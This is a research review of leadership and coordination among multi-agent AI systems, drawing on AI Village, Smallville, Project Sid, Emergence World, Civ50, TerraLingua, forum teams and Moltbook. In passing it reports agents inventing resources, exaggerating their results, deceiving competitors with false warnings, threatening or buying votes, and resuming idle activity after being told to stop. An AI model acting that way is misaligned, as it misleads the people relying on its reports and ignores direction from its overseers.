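| o4-mini | Chattiest, but present for only two hours | Not described |
| o3 | Unusually varied vocabulary | Invented resources, spent weeks on spreadsheets |
| GPT-5 | Longest sentences, no contractions | Began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Longest-running | Always on task, slowest |
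| Claude Opus 4 | Shortest sentences | Fairly consistent top contributor, exaggerated its results |
| Grok 4 | Shortest messages | Confused by Sage's software |

The counts come from the chat, but Sage did not count instructions or check whether teammates carried them out. Even the differences in chattiness may have little to do with the models, since Tekofsky attributes them mostly to how quickly each model's servers respond and to the Village's software.

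Tekofsky also noticed that OpenAI's models came top on measures of style, while Anthropic's models got more done. She is cautious about this pattern. Half of the 12 models came from OpenAI, so its models would come top on any three measures by luck one time in eight. Luck is a somewhat better explanation than those odds suggest, because Sage examined many more than three measures and could pick out the most striking. In any case, a rich vocabulary is not evidence of leadership. Tekofsky notes that o3, which had the unusual vocabulary, also won the most debates and did well at the negotiation game Diplomacy. Those results fit with o3's success in getting teammates to accept its claims, but o3 is a single agent.

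*The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky's set of character sketches, deals more directly with who influences whom. It describes how o3, at its worst, sent the entire Village after something o3 had made up. At other times o3 ignored the goal and worked alone, once filling 856 rows of a "master spreadsheet". Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced the other agents without assigning them tasks. It complained about faulty software so persistently that they began to doubt their own computers.

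These are staff impressions, written to entertain, and the staff can be wrong. In August 2025 the agents asked for help finding a spreadsheet that o3 had made for a group project. The staff couldn't find it either and assumed that the agents had imagined it, as they had imagined the mailing list. The spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name the file.

o3's preoccupation with spreadsheets does recur. The model-written timeline has it scrolling through a spreadsheet's version history for days during the benchmark goal in July 2025. In August, when the goal was to complete as many games as possible, it spent the week searching its browser history for a spreadsheet. Tekofsky reports the same neglect of assigned goals in GPT-5. Together with GPT-4.1's reports and o4-mini's first day, this gives some support to the idea that OpenAI's models of that period were quick to set up trackers,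 forms and procedures.

The idea needs testing, though. The Village has usually run only one copy of each model, with one memory file, and Tekofsky points out that nobody can tell which habits come from the model and which from that copy's history. In her example, once Gemini's notes contained 37 complaints about interface errors, it expected its next misplaced click to be another such error, and a single correction from the staff did little to change that. A fresh copy of o3 might have had no interest in spreadsheets. Staff also tend to write about memorable events, so they would probably not blog about a coordinator who quietly sent everyone the right link.

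Newer agents may behave differently. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, did not abandon goals for spreadsheets or invent resources. The Village's recent goals may also offer fewer chances to see who takes charge. Each agent has been pursuing its own target since July 2026, according to the memory file published in AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

### When coordination replaces the work

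A group can also spend its time organizing a task it never carries out. During the first charity goal, the agents wrote so many progress trackers and reports that the staff had to urge them to do something else. They also duplicated one another's work tracking the donations. According to the model-written timeline, they spent two weeks in July 2025 writing documentation for a benchmark before the staff told them to take the tests.

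Kozobarich describes how such a project can grow without anyone ordering it. The agents had gained a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world and were discussing how to use it. Opus 4 proposed a global artwork visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The others then added buried time capsules, environmental measurements, surveys of public infrastructure and events across 24 time zones, praising each new suggestion. All this took about five minutes. o3 immediately began a flowchart of how data would move through the project, which the agents called the Global Data Mosaic.

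The agents then lost two full days because only o3 could open the data collection form, according to the timeline. A person eventually found the right link, and some agents discovered they couldn't type in the form anyway.

Kozobarich argues that each step in the Mosaic discussion made sense on its own and that the project failed because the steps accumulated. That seems right. The agents wasted time on the mailing list because they followed one teammate too readily, but in the Mosaic discussion nobody was in a position to reject an idea. A leader who did so might have saved the project.

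Newer agents still sometimes do this. During the 2026 event, DeepSeek-V3.2, which was in the other chat room with a different goal, posted monitoring updates about every two minutes. It received an automated message to stop and take productive action. It paused for eight minutes and then resumed, according to the model-written summary.

It is harder to show that all this organizing made the results worse. Kozobarich recounts a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders in which the agents worried that people wouldn't trust an AI-run campaign and put more effort into procedures for verifying donations than into reaching donors. This was probably the charity goal of April 2026. It raised $510 from 17 donors and produced 29 campaign pages, according to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). A year earlier, weaker models had raised almost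 four times as much.

But Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to the audience. Most donations in 2025 came from people following the project, and fewer of them were excited about it in 2026. They could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty. Kozobarich herself mentions that the agents weren't allowed to contact strangers without approval. Because so much else changed between the two years, the totals can't show how much the extra procedure reduced donations.

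### Sage's lessons from nine months

Tekofsky's review of the Village covers April to December 2025, when 19 models worked on 16 goals. Tekofsky is most confident that later models were much better at staying on task. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 8, and when the agents built a digital museum, it made 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8. Most of the episodes involving o3 and GPT-4.1 therefore describe models that newer ones have since overtaken.

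One unreliable agent can also lower the performance of a whole team. Tekofsky attributes this partly to the agents' tendency to agree with each other, which spreads false claims to agents that would not have come up with them on their own. Sage removed o3 after months of such problems. It also keeps the most capable models in a separate room so that older ones don't distract them.

Sharing information also helped in at least one case. During the week of games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When Sage ran the same goal again without letting the agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had landed on. This comparison, one of the few of its kind in the Village, shows that agents changed what they did because of a teammate's message, without being ordered to. Kozobarich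 similarly saw that when one agent announced at the end of the day that it was wrapping up, others tended to wrap up too.

It is less clear whether the group gained from working together. Sage gave a few of the Village's goals to an agent working alone, and Tekofsky reports that this agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. She gives no scores for these trials. If the finding holds up, the benefits of coordinating in 2025 were small, or the time lost to episodes like the mailing list cancelled them out. Tekofsky thinks the best agents may be more capable alone than they appear in the Village, because weaker ones sometimes derail them.

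## Did leaders arise by themselves in simulated towns and Minecraft worlds?

In most of these simulations, the experimenters gave the leading agents an advantage before the run began, in the form of a plan, an opinion or an official role. The clearest exception is Civ50, a Minecraft colony of 50 agents. Nobody had put the agent Ada in charge, but nearly all the others wrote to it first, and it was soon running the settlement. Ada's name came first in the directory, which may have given it the kind of advantage that leaders in other simulations got from their prompts.

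### A party host and a candidate for mayor

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a small town in the style of the game The Sims, and let 25 agents live there for two game days. All ran on a version of GPT-3.5. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job, family and acquaintances, which the software split into separate memories.

One agent's plan spreads only if the others hear about it, remember it and find time for it. The software handles this through memory, reflection and planning.

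An agent's memory stream is a long list of sentences describing what it has seen, said and done. The list soon outgrows the prompt, so the software scores every memory and includes only the highest-scoring ones:

*score* = *recency* + *importance* + *relevance*.

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved it, so about 89% of the score remains after a full day. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The software rescales each score to between 0 and 1, then adds the three together. An agent planning for Valentine's Day could therefore retrieve the memory of yesterday's invitation ahead of the memory of this morning's breakfast.

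Reflection turns memories into general conclusions. An agent reflects when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model generates three questions from the agent's latest 100 memories, retrieves memories relevant to each question, and draws conclusions from them, such as that a student called Klaus is dedicated to his research. These conclusions also go into the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them.

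The model first outlines the agent's day in five to eight parts, then breaks these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent keeps checking what is happening around it and either continues with the plan or reacts. If it reacts, the software rewrites the rest of the plan.

Two agents started with news to spread. Isabella Rodriguez, at the town's café, planned to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m., and Sam Moore was running for mayor. Park and colleagues wrote other characters in ways that could help the news spread. They gave Maria, a friend of Isabella's and a regular at the café, a crush on Klaus, and Maria later invited him to the party. John Lin, the pharmacist, already thought well of Sam and had a colleague to discuss local politics with.

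After two days, Park and colleagues asked all 25 agents about both pieces of news and checked every "yes" against the conversation in which the agent had heard the news. Thirteen agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about the candidacy. The share of agent pairs who knew each other also rose from 17% to 74%, which gave news more routes through the town.

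Of the twelve agents that had heard about the party from Isabella or others, only five came. Of the seven that didn't, three said they had other commitments, including a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The number of agents that know about a plan is therefore a poor measure of how many follow it.

Isabella asked Maria to help decorate the café, and Maria agreed, which is a small case of one agent directing another. But other agents also influenced Isabella. They proposed a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event for the party, and Isabella rarely refused. Eventually it told an interviewer that it was very interested in English literature, which had not been part of its character.

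Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, made the agents too cooperative. If so, an agent in Smallville may get its way simply because it asked.

The evidence for Sam as a leader is weaker still, since Park and colleagues measured who had heard of his candidacy, not who supported it. In the sample conversations, Tom Moreno tells Isabella that Sam is out of touch with the community, but John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and another friend have all agreed to vote for Sam. A user could also create a rival candidate with one sentence. When a user playing John's "inner voice" told him to run, he entered the race and told his family.

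### Roles, taxes and priests in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes similar experiments in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and build with blocks. The groups ranged from a handful of agents to more than 1,000, though the largest runs overloaded the game server.

Altera wanted agents that could talk and act at the same time, which makes them harder to lead. If one model call writes an agent's messages and another chooses its actions, the agent may promise a teammate a pickaxe and then go exploring instead of delivering it.

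Altera's architecture, called PIANO, runs ten modules side by side, including ones for memory, goals, social awareness and speech. A central module, the cognitive controller, receives a filtered summary of the other modules' information and makes one high-level decision. It sends this decision to the modules that control speech and action, so that the agent's words and actions are more likely to match.

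Altera put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes to see whether they would specialize. All had the same personality, the same knowledge of the surroundings and the same goal of creating an efficient community. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent reviewed its current task based on what the others were doing. GPT-4o later labeled each agent's role from sets of five successive tasks.

The agents became farmers, miners, guards, engineers, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly stayed in these roles. Their actions matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. Without the module that tracks other agents, the roles became more alike and didn't last. Changing the village's goal produced other roles, such as scouts and strategists in a military society and curators in an artistic one.

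The agents in these villages divided the work among themselves, with no one visibly assigning it. An agent that sees plenty of farmers can decide to mine without being told. The prompts told agents to keep their current task unless they had finished it, which probably made the roles more stable. GPT-4o labeled some agents "strategists" based on their own tasks, but the analysis doesn't track whether other agents carried out their plans, so the label doesn't show that they led others.

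Personality can also give some agents an advantage. In runs with 50 agents of different personalities, introverted agents received fewer social ties than extroverted ones. An agent may therefore be at the center of such a network because of the personality someone wrote for it.

Altera's tax experiment comes closer to leadership, but Altera explicitly assigned the influential roles. Each 20-minute run had 25 ordinary citizens, an election manager, and three influencers who either all favored higher taxes or all favored lower taxes.

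1. For the first ten minutes, the constitution required citizens to deposit 20% of their belongings in community chests. They had a 20-second window to do so every two minutes.
2. At minute 5, the citizens and influencers commented on the constitution.
3. At minute 6, the election manager turned the comments into amendments.
4. At minute 7, the citizens voted. By minute 8, the software had counted the votes and updated the constitution.
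5. At minute 10, everyone received the new version, and five more rounds of tax followed.

Before the change, citizens paid about 20%, whatever the influencers told them. Afterwards, payments rose in the runs with pro-tax influencers and fell in those with anti-tax influencers. In one anti-tax run, the citizens lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%.

As a control, Altera also ran a version in which the constitution stayed fixed despite the comments, and payments did not change. The influencers could change what citizens said and how they voted, but citizens paid a different amount only after the law changed. When the researchers removed the social, goal-setting and grounding modules, payments rose after the midpoint whichever side the influencers were on.

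The experiment is good evidence that a few persuasive agents can change how a larger group behaves by influencing its rules, although each version had only four repeats. It isn't evidence that such agents emerge by themselves, because Altera told the influencers to persuade others. The prompt for Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, calls it a "warrior and community leader", gives it an opinion and tells it to approach others and win them over. The citizens weren't told to obey, so their response was their own. Every version included influencers, so the experiment can't show what the citizens would have decided without them.

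The election manager had even more formal power than the influencers, since it decided how to turn everyone's comments into proposals. Its prompt described it as "essentially a legislator", so handling every new law does not by itself make it an emergent leader.

Altera also assigned the religious leaders in *Project Sid*. In a single run with 500 agents, it made 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and gave them a strong wish to convert others. The number of agents using the religion's vocabulary was still rising after two hours, but *Project Sid* counted using the word "spaghetti" as an indirect conversion, which is a generous definition. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes some agents as taking on roles as leaders and priests, which makes the priesthood sound more spontaneous than it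 was.

Altera also tried an openly assigned hierarchy. Digital Humanity's *What is Project Sid?* describes a queen that gave tasks to managers, which passed them on to workers. When one agent lower in the hierarchy communicated badly, the group moved further and further from the original goal, even with a leader at the top.

Altera acknowledges that its agents had no strong drives of their own, such as curiosity or a wish to survive, and that their models had learned from existing human knowledge. According to its report, the agents therefore cannot show how institutions such as democracy arise from nothing.

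### Who wrote the laws in Emergence World?

*Emergence World* gave its agents a town hall and much more time. Each of its five towns had ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Any agent at the town hall could propose a law, and those present could vote on it. A proposal needed 70% approval to pass, and some could have lasting effects, such as creating or removing an agent.

In *Emergence World*, all the towns drew on the same list of ten roles, including a scientist, an engineer, a conflict mediator, a "community anchor" and an "innovation leader". These roles appear in the agents' standing instructions but don't restrict what they can do, so a mediator can still propose laws. An agent called a leader may also have no followers.

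The towns used their voting systems very differently.

| Town's model | Votes and proposals | Share of votes in favor | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 332 votes on 58 proposals | 98% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate number | 55–85% | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few before the town collapsed | About 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Some proposals but no votes | None | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | Most votes of any town | About 63% | 3 |

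Fortune (2026) reports the same range for both Gemini and Grok. The Grok and mixed-town percentages come from DigiconAsia, which presents them as shares of proposals passed or rejected. But they are probably shares of individual votes, since that is how the platform measures approval.

Voters in the Claude town cast only about seven votes that weren't in favor during the whole run, which makes it hard to identify a successful lawmaker there. If nearly every proposal passes regardless of its author, passing one is weak evidence that the others follow that author. The researchers class approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, though they think the large number of votes points to real engagement. On average, fewer than six agents voted on each proposal, so some of the town usually didn't vote.

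The published totals are for whole towns, so they don't show whether one agent wrote most of the laws, but a researcher could count each agent's proposals in the released logs. Some inequality would appear by luck. If each of the ten agents were equally likely to write each of the Claude town's 58 proposals, the busiest would typically write nine or ten, and would write 13 or more only about 4% of the time. Even a count that high wouldn't show that a leader had arisen by itself if the busiest agent was the innovation leader, because its role might have encouraged it to make proposals.

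An effective lawmaker may be easiest to spot in the Gemini or mixed town, where voters disagreed more, because an agent whose proposals kept passing while others' failed would stand out. A researcher would also have to rule out agents that bought votes or threatened their neighbors. Emergence AI checks suspected vote-buying against its records but has not yet measured threats systematically.

An approved proposal could also have no effect. In the mixed town, where seven of the ten agents died, the survivors approved a proposal to create a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, wrote a welcome protocol and published a letter explaining how much a fourth member would change. Although the proposal failed, its author clearly influenced what the others worked on, much as o3 did with its mailing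 list in the AI Village.

Emergence AI ran each town several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent, but its figures describe one representative run of each. These figures can show that agents based on different models governed themselves differently under the same rules, but not whether the same agent or role would lead every time.

### How Ada came to run a colony

Civ50 had far less seeding. PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft* attributes it to "Agents in Games", a report by the company Olam Labs and Y Combinator Labs, a start-up investor's research lab. The researchers put 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol into a Minecraft world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilization. The agents could message each other, run programs, share documents and look each other up in a directory. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that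 nobody assigned positions or set up a government system.

Within 90 seconds the agents had cut down almost every tree in reach. Meanwhile, 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, who was listed first in the directory. Ada received 616 direct messages during the run, about 10% of the roughly 5,900 messages the colony exchanged. An even share among 50 agents would be 2%.

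Ada also wrote a plan for the settlement and began to decide what to build, where to store things and who should do which task. Others asked its permission before acting. Both are stronger evidence of leadership than receiving messages. Xataka's *Pusieron a unos agentes de IA a jugar al Minecraft* adds that Ada had no rivals and that there was no vote. On these accounts, Ada fits the definition of an emergent leader better than any agent in the earlier simulations.

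After the third night, Ada gave its most consequential order, telling the others to stop digging and exploring far away and to wait in closed, lit shelters until they received short, safe tasks. Many agents stayed in the shelters, and food became scarce. When agents follow an order that leaves them short of food, that is normally strong evidence of leadership.

The agents might have stayed inside without Ada's order, though, and most may already have been doing so. Zombies, skeletons and spiders had killed agents 22 times during the first night, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, and the colony's log listed 34 deaths by the end. (Xataka puts all 34 on the first night, which conflicts with the other accounts.) Dead agents came back to life at once and lost only their equipment, but the colony had already become cautious. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms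 unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that it gave up many of its ambitious projects after that first night.

An agent called Ines kept a record of who was hungry and which chest held which fish. It chose this role for itself, as the farmers and miners of *Project Sid* had. The record would have been useful to anyone handing out food, and an agent that controls such a record can shape decisions without giving orders. But Ines is better described as a specialist than a second leader, because nothing in the accounts shows that it told others what to do.

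Other rules grew out of small incidents. Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent, Noor, but a third agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it. The colony held an explicitly blameless review and decided that food should go into chests labeled with names. Berliner Zeitung reports that the word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of them warnings. The counts show the rule spreading, but not whether Ada or someone else pushed for it.

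The colony also created largely unnecessary jobs. Four agents spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. Another agent, Bram, asked eleven colleagues for string to make a fishing rod before killing a spider to get some. By then Bram was too hungry to walk to the water and gave the rod away. Ada's leadership didn't prevent this waste, and Ada's order to wait for assignments may have encouraged agents to ask before acting.

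The researchers apparently didn't intend the directory's order to matter, but 49 copies of one model, all looking for someone to contact, are likely to choose the same agent. After those first contacts, Ada knew more than anyone else about what the others were doing, which made it a sensible agent to ask again. Although the researchers hadn't designated a leader, their software gave Ada a better starting position. Reversing the directory in some runs and shuffling it in others would show how much the order mattered. The researchers have released the software, so others could run this test.

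So far, Civ50 is one run with one model. In a separate set of games by the same researchers, teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents played a combat game called Mindustry against teams of Claude agents. Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions democratically. Agents running the same GPT model had gathered around Ada in Civ50, so they don't seem to need a central leader in every setting. The GPT teams won six of the seven games, but the two sides used different models, so the score can't show whether having a leader helps or hurts.

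### Orders written on the ground

Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) can influence others even after dying. They live on a grid, where they search for food, have offspring and eventually die. They can also create artifacts, pieces of text that stay in the world for others to find, change or pass on. Agents can only communicate with others nearby, but an artifact may reach agents that never met the one that wrote it.

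Much of this coordination needs no leader. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), the developer's own account, describes notes that agents left about food and routes across the grid. When food was scarce, one agent created an "Energy Sharing Hub" and invited others to transfer 10 units of energy. An agent that follows a route from a note is using another agent's work, but the note's author hasn't necessarily told it to do anything.

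One agent appointed itself coordinator and created an artifact called "Command Beacon", which ordered all agents to report to a particular square and threatened those that refused. Others responded with artifacts including a "Freedom Manifesto", which called such mandates outdated and urged agents to pursue their own goals. In contrast to the overly agreeable residents of Smallville, these replies show that agents don't always go along with orders. They don't show how many agents went to the square or whether the manifesto changed anyone's mind.

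Agents can also use artifacts to steer others by deceiving them. One agent put up a false warning about food so that competitors would go elsewhere while it collected the food. Any competitors that left did what the agent wanted without accepting it as a leader, so counting only changes in behavior would confuse deception with leadership.

In another setting, agents divided roles by personality trait. A shared guide suggested that agents high in openness explore unknown areas and those high in conscientiousness improve routes. The agents wrote the guide themselves, but their traits gave them a ready-made way to divide the work. Cognizant compares the conflict over the beacon to early struggles over governance. That comparison seems too strong for an exchange of a few texts.

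### What the experimenters planted

Some agents in these worlds started with advantages, ranging from a formal role for Altera's election manager to a place at the top of a list for Ada. These advantages left different amounts for the group to decide.

The clearest measurements of influence come from Altera's tax experiment, where researchers planted the influence. Civ50 has a more convincing example of a leader that nobody planted, but it wasn't repeated. A stronger test would run the same colony many times, with no influencers and a shuffled directory, and add one agent with a plan to half of the runs. If leaders appeared equally often in both halves, the plan wouldn't be necessary. If the agent with the plan usually took over, many apparently spontaneous leaders in simulated towns might have become leaders because of a few lines in their starting memories.

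| Simulation | Group size | Length | Repeats | What the experimenters seeded | Unseeded leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville (Park and colleagues) | 25 | 2 game days | 1 full run | Characters, a party plan and a candidacy | Little; Isabella got help, but with a seeded plan |
| Village roles (*Project Sid*) | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per type of village | Shared goal and identical traits | Specialists, but no demonstrated leader |
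| Tax experiment (*Project Sid*) | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per version | 3 influencers, 1 election manager and occupations | None demonstrated |
| Spread of a religion (*Project Sid*) | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | 20 priests | None demonstrated |
| *Emergence World* | 10 in each of 5 towns | Up to 15 days | Several, with one reported per town | Roles, including an innovation leader | Unclear from town totals |
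| Civ50 (Ámbito) | 50 | 3 hours | 1 | Shared goal; directory order favored Ada | Ada, on press accounts |
| *TerraLingua* | Changes with births and deaths | Spans several generations | Several | Survival pressures and, in one setting, personality traits | One attempt to take command, which others resisted |

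## How often does one agent take charge when no roles are given?

One agent rarely takes charge, according to the best count available. Wang and colleagues examined 707 runs in which copies of one model shared a forum and had no assigned roles. In five of them (0.7%), a single agent gave most of the instructions. The rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. All five leaders appeared on the same task, where the rate was several times higher.

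Stories such as Ada's in Civ50 don't show how often one agent takes charge, because nobody knows how many similar colonies would have had no agent like Ada. Measuring a rate requires many runs from the same starting point, including those in which no agent takes charge.

### A forum the agents could ignore

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether many small teams solve hard problems better than many agents working alone, which required hundreds of teams. Their 12 tasks lasted 12 hours each and ranged from speeding up code for graphics chips to completing mathematical proofs. The leadership count covers 11 of these tasks and teams of 2 to 32 agents, all copies of Qwen3.8-27B.

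Each agent had its own computer and its own copy of the whole task. Teammates were connected only through the forum. A post could hold an entire solution, and the software added the author's current best score to each post, so teammates could see who was doing well.

Each agent's standing instructions described it as one of several "independently attacking this exact task". The instructions didn't forbid an agent from organizing the others but gave it little reason to, since it could finish the task without ever opening the forum. A low rate of leadership is unsurprising under these conditions. The agents still talked a lot, writing 166,831 posts, or about 236 per run.

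### Five runs out of 707

Wang and colleagues counted instructions addressed to a named teammate. In 149 runs, agents gave at least eight such instructions per run, and in five of those runs one agent gave most of them. All five runs involved small teams working on Borden Source Inversion, the search for a source of groundwater contamination in which agent\_2 took charge.

The rate changes with the set of runs one divides by.

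| Runs counted | Runs with one dominant instructor | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 707 | 5 | 0.7% |
| The 149 with at least eight instructions | 5 | 3.4% |
| About 101 on the Borden task | 5 | About 5% |
| About 40 Borden runs with two to five agents | 5, if "small" means five or fewer | About 12% |

The last row is a rough estimate because it assumes about ten runs at each team size, and Wang and colleagues don't say how small the five teams were. Even the first figure is uncertain, since it is based on only five cases. If the 707 runs were a random sample of such teams, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.6%.

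In a typical run, the most directive agent wrote about a third of the instructions. Chance would produce a similar share. If five agents split eight instructions at random, the busiest writes 40% of them on average, and with ten agents it writes about 30%. A third is therefore no reason to think that most teams had even a weak leader.

A majority is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on the size of the team. When eight instructions are split at random, one agent gives more than half of them nearly three times in four in a team of two, and about one time in 20 in a team of five. A run that barely reaches the threshold could therefore have a dominant instructor by chance. Chance can hardly explain Agent\_2's 31 of 56 instructions, even allowing for posts that contained several instructions, because a random split among five agents would give any agent that many less than once in a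 million tries.

The threshold also misses some leaders. In a team of 32, an agent could write 40% of the instructions, have most of them carried out and still not count as a leader. A run might also not count if one agent led for the first half and another for the second. Orders to the whole team, such as "nobody try this setting again", don't count because they name nobody, so the threshold could miss an agent that ran its team largely through such rules.

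On the other hand, the threshold may include agents that nobody followed, since it counts the instructions an agent gave, not whether teammates acted on them. Wang and colleagues read only one of the five runs in full, and confirmed that teammates obeyed in that run. Teammates may have ignored the instructions in the other four, so the study documents one emergent leader and four possible ones.

### How agent\_2 ran its team

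A Borden answer is nine numbers describing the source's position, size, concentration and timing. Each agent could submit only once every two minutes, so the team of five had at most 150 attempts an hour. Whenever two agents tried the same numbers, they wasted an attempt.

Agent\_2 took charge just after agent\_4 reached a breakthrough score of 56.7 about 85 minutes into the run. In its plan, agent\_2 thanked agent\_4, listed the settings that everyone should now hold fixed, and divided the remaining search directions among the team, taking some itself.

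Within five minutes of posting the plan, agent\_2 was making rules for everyone. It warned the team not to raise the source's z coordinate because an earlier attempt had scored only 5.7. Two teammates disagreed about raising it. Agent\_1 thought a higher value was promising, while agent\_0 expected it to score between 5 and 15.

Agent\_2 settled the dispute by allowing only one test, which it ran itself. It announced beforehand which result would prove agent\_0 right and require agent\_1 to drop the idea. The answer scored 10.4, within agent\_0's range, and agent\_2 declared the direction closed for the whole team. The procedure was fair to both sides, which may have made the ruling easier to accept.

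About three hours in, the team was following a line of settings along which the score kept rising. Agent\_2 gave each teammate a set of numbers to submit and a place in a queue, so that one agent could submit while another waited out its two minutes. Four minutes later, agent\_2 replaced the queue in response to a new result.

The teammates went along with this and said why. Agent\_1 withdrew its own theory after a test contradicted it and wrote that agent\_2's approach had been right. It later took its place in the new queue, citing agent\_2's post. Agent\_3 opened the post containing its assignment within two minutes. Across all the Qwen teams, a post that refers to an earlier one typically comes 13 minutes after it. A relay with two-minute slots would fail at that pace, so this team paid unusually close attention to agent\_2.

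The most demanding order came after almost five hours. Agent\_4 had just wasted an attempt by submitting the same numbers as agent\_2. Agent\_2 reserved the main line of search for itself and told agent\_4 to wait for a particular later step, and agent\_4 agreed. Fifty minutes later, agent\_2 took that step too and told agent\_4 to stand by, and agent\_4 agreed again.

Agent\_4's submissions fell by more than half during the hold, or about a dozen fewer attempts over fifty minutes, according to the judge's log. But agent\_4 also wrote that it would resubmit each new best answer the team found, which would keep its score level with the others'. By obeying, it gave up attempts but probably very few points, so the hold is somewhat weaker evidence of authority than the drop in submissions suggests.

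Wang and colleagues describe the five dominant agents as giving most of the instructions for the whole run. For Agent\_2, this can only be true of the total number of instructions, because it was in charge for about five of the twelve hours. It posted its last coordinating message after 6.7 hours, with more than five hours left.

The team ranked fourth among the ten five-agent teams on this task. Wang and colleagues don't explain why they chose this one of the five runs, and the other four might look less orderly.

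### Do agents defer to whoever is ahead?

A team might follow its top scorer even when no one gives orders. To check this, Wang and colleagues searched 203 Qwen runs on the Borden task and a machine-learning task for posts in which an agent agreed with or rejected a teammate. They counted only posts that named the teammate or cited one of its posts.

Agents agreed with each other more than three times as often as they disagreed, but they didn't favor the agent that was ahead. The current top scorer received 17.5% of the agreements and 17.5% of the rejections. If agents deferred to the top scorer, its share of the agreements would be larger than its share of the rejections.

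Teammates pay somewhat more attention to agents with good scores. They read the best-scoring agent's posts 1.26 times as often as they would if reads were split equally among agents, and the worst-scoring agents' posts 0.85 times as often.

Agents can also defer without writing that they agree. In one nine-agent Borden run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a newly found solution within ten minutes of its announcement, and eight of the nine agents finished on the same score. The six were copying a result rather than taking orders from its author. Copying was common in 61% of Borden teams, compared with 11% of teams overall.

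Habits spread in a similar way. In 86% of Borden teams, agents began announcing the numbers they were about to try so that no other agent would try them. Once one agent started, 88% of its teammates followed. The agent that started the habit changed how the team worked, possibly without telling any other agent what to do. Perhaps these agents usually coordinate this way, which would help explain why so few teams had a leader.

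Announcing which numbers they would try didn't always keep agents from repeating each other's work. In the two runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements to submissions, the agent reserved new numbers and tried them within two minutes in 43% of cases. In a third of cases, a teammate had already tried the same numbers minutes earlier. A coordinator that tracks who has tried what could prevent some of this waste.

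### Most agents on Moltbook are peripheral

Moltbook, the social network for agents, has far more members than any of these teams and no common task. In *Molt Dynamics*, Yee and Sharma (2026) studied 90,704 agents active in Moltbook's first three weeks. They mapped which agents replied to which, computed five measures of each agent's place in that network, and used an algorithm to sort the agents into groups.

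| Group | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity periphery | 84,822 | 93.5% |
| Active contributors | 4,482 | 4.9% |
| Specialized connectors | 1,322 | 1.5% |
| Hubs, super-connectors and one outlier | 78 | Under 0.1% |

The analysis included only agents that had done something, so the 93.5% are peripheral rather than inactive. The share of completely inactive agents is less certain. Yee and Sharma report that more than 770,000 agents had registered, which would mean that about 88% never appear among the active ones. But in places they also describe the 770,000 as active, so the 88% is at best a rough estimate.

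The 78 agents at the center aren't necessarily leaders, since an agent can become a hub just by exchanging many replies. The 0.1% also doesn't show that leaders are rarer on Moltbook than in the forum teams, because it is a share of agents, while the 0.7% is a share of teams. If every team of five had one leader, 100% of teams would have a leader but only 20% of agents would be leaders.

Yee and Sharma also warn against reading much into the groups. The score for how well the groups separate is very high (0.91 out of 1), mainly because the huge periphery is uniform. When they grouped agents by 42 features that also covered what the agents posted and when, the score fell to 0.45, because agents differed much less in how they behaved than in how connected they were.

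There was also little joint work for anyone to lead. Of 60,045 technical discussions, only 164 met the study's definition of collaboration, which required at least three agents, five comments and half an hour. Posting styles rarely spread either. Yee and Sharma found 10,000 cases of a phrase or idea passing between agents but only six of a posting style, though their method may have missed some. The platform also limited each agent to one post every 30 minutes. By comparison, Agent\_2 replaced a whole queue of assignments after four minutes.

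Other studies also found that a few agents get much of the attention. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of all engagement. However, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that influence on Moltbook was short-lived and that no agent stayed dominant.

Some of this attention may go to agents that are highly active simply because their owners keep prompting them. Posting on Moltbook peaks during North American and European business hours, which *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites as a sign that people often trigger the posts.

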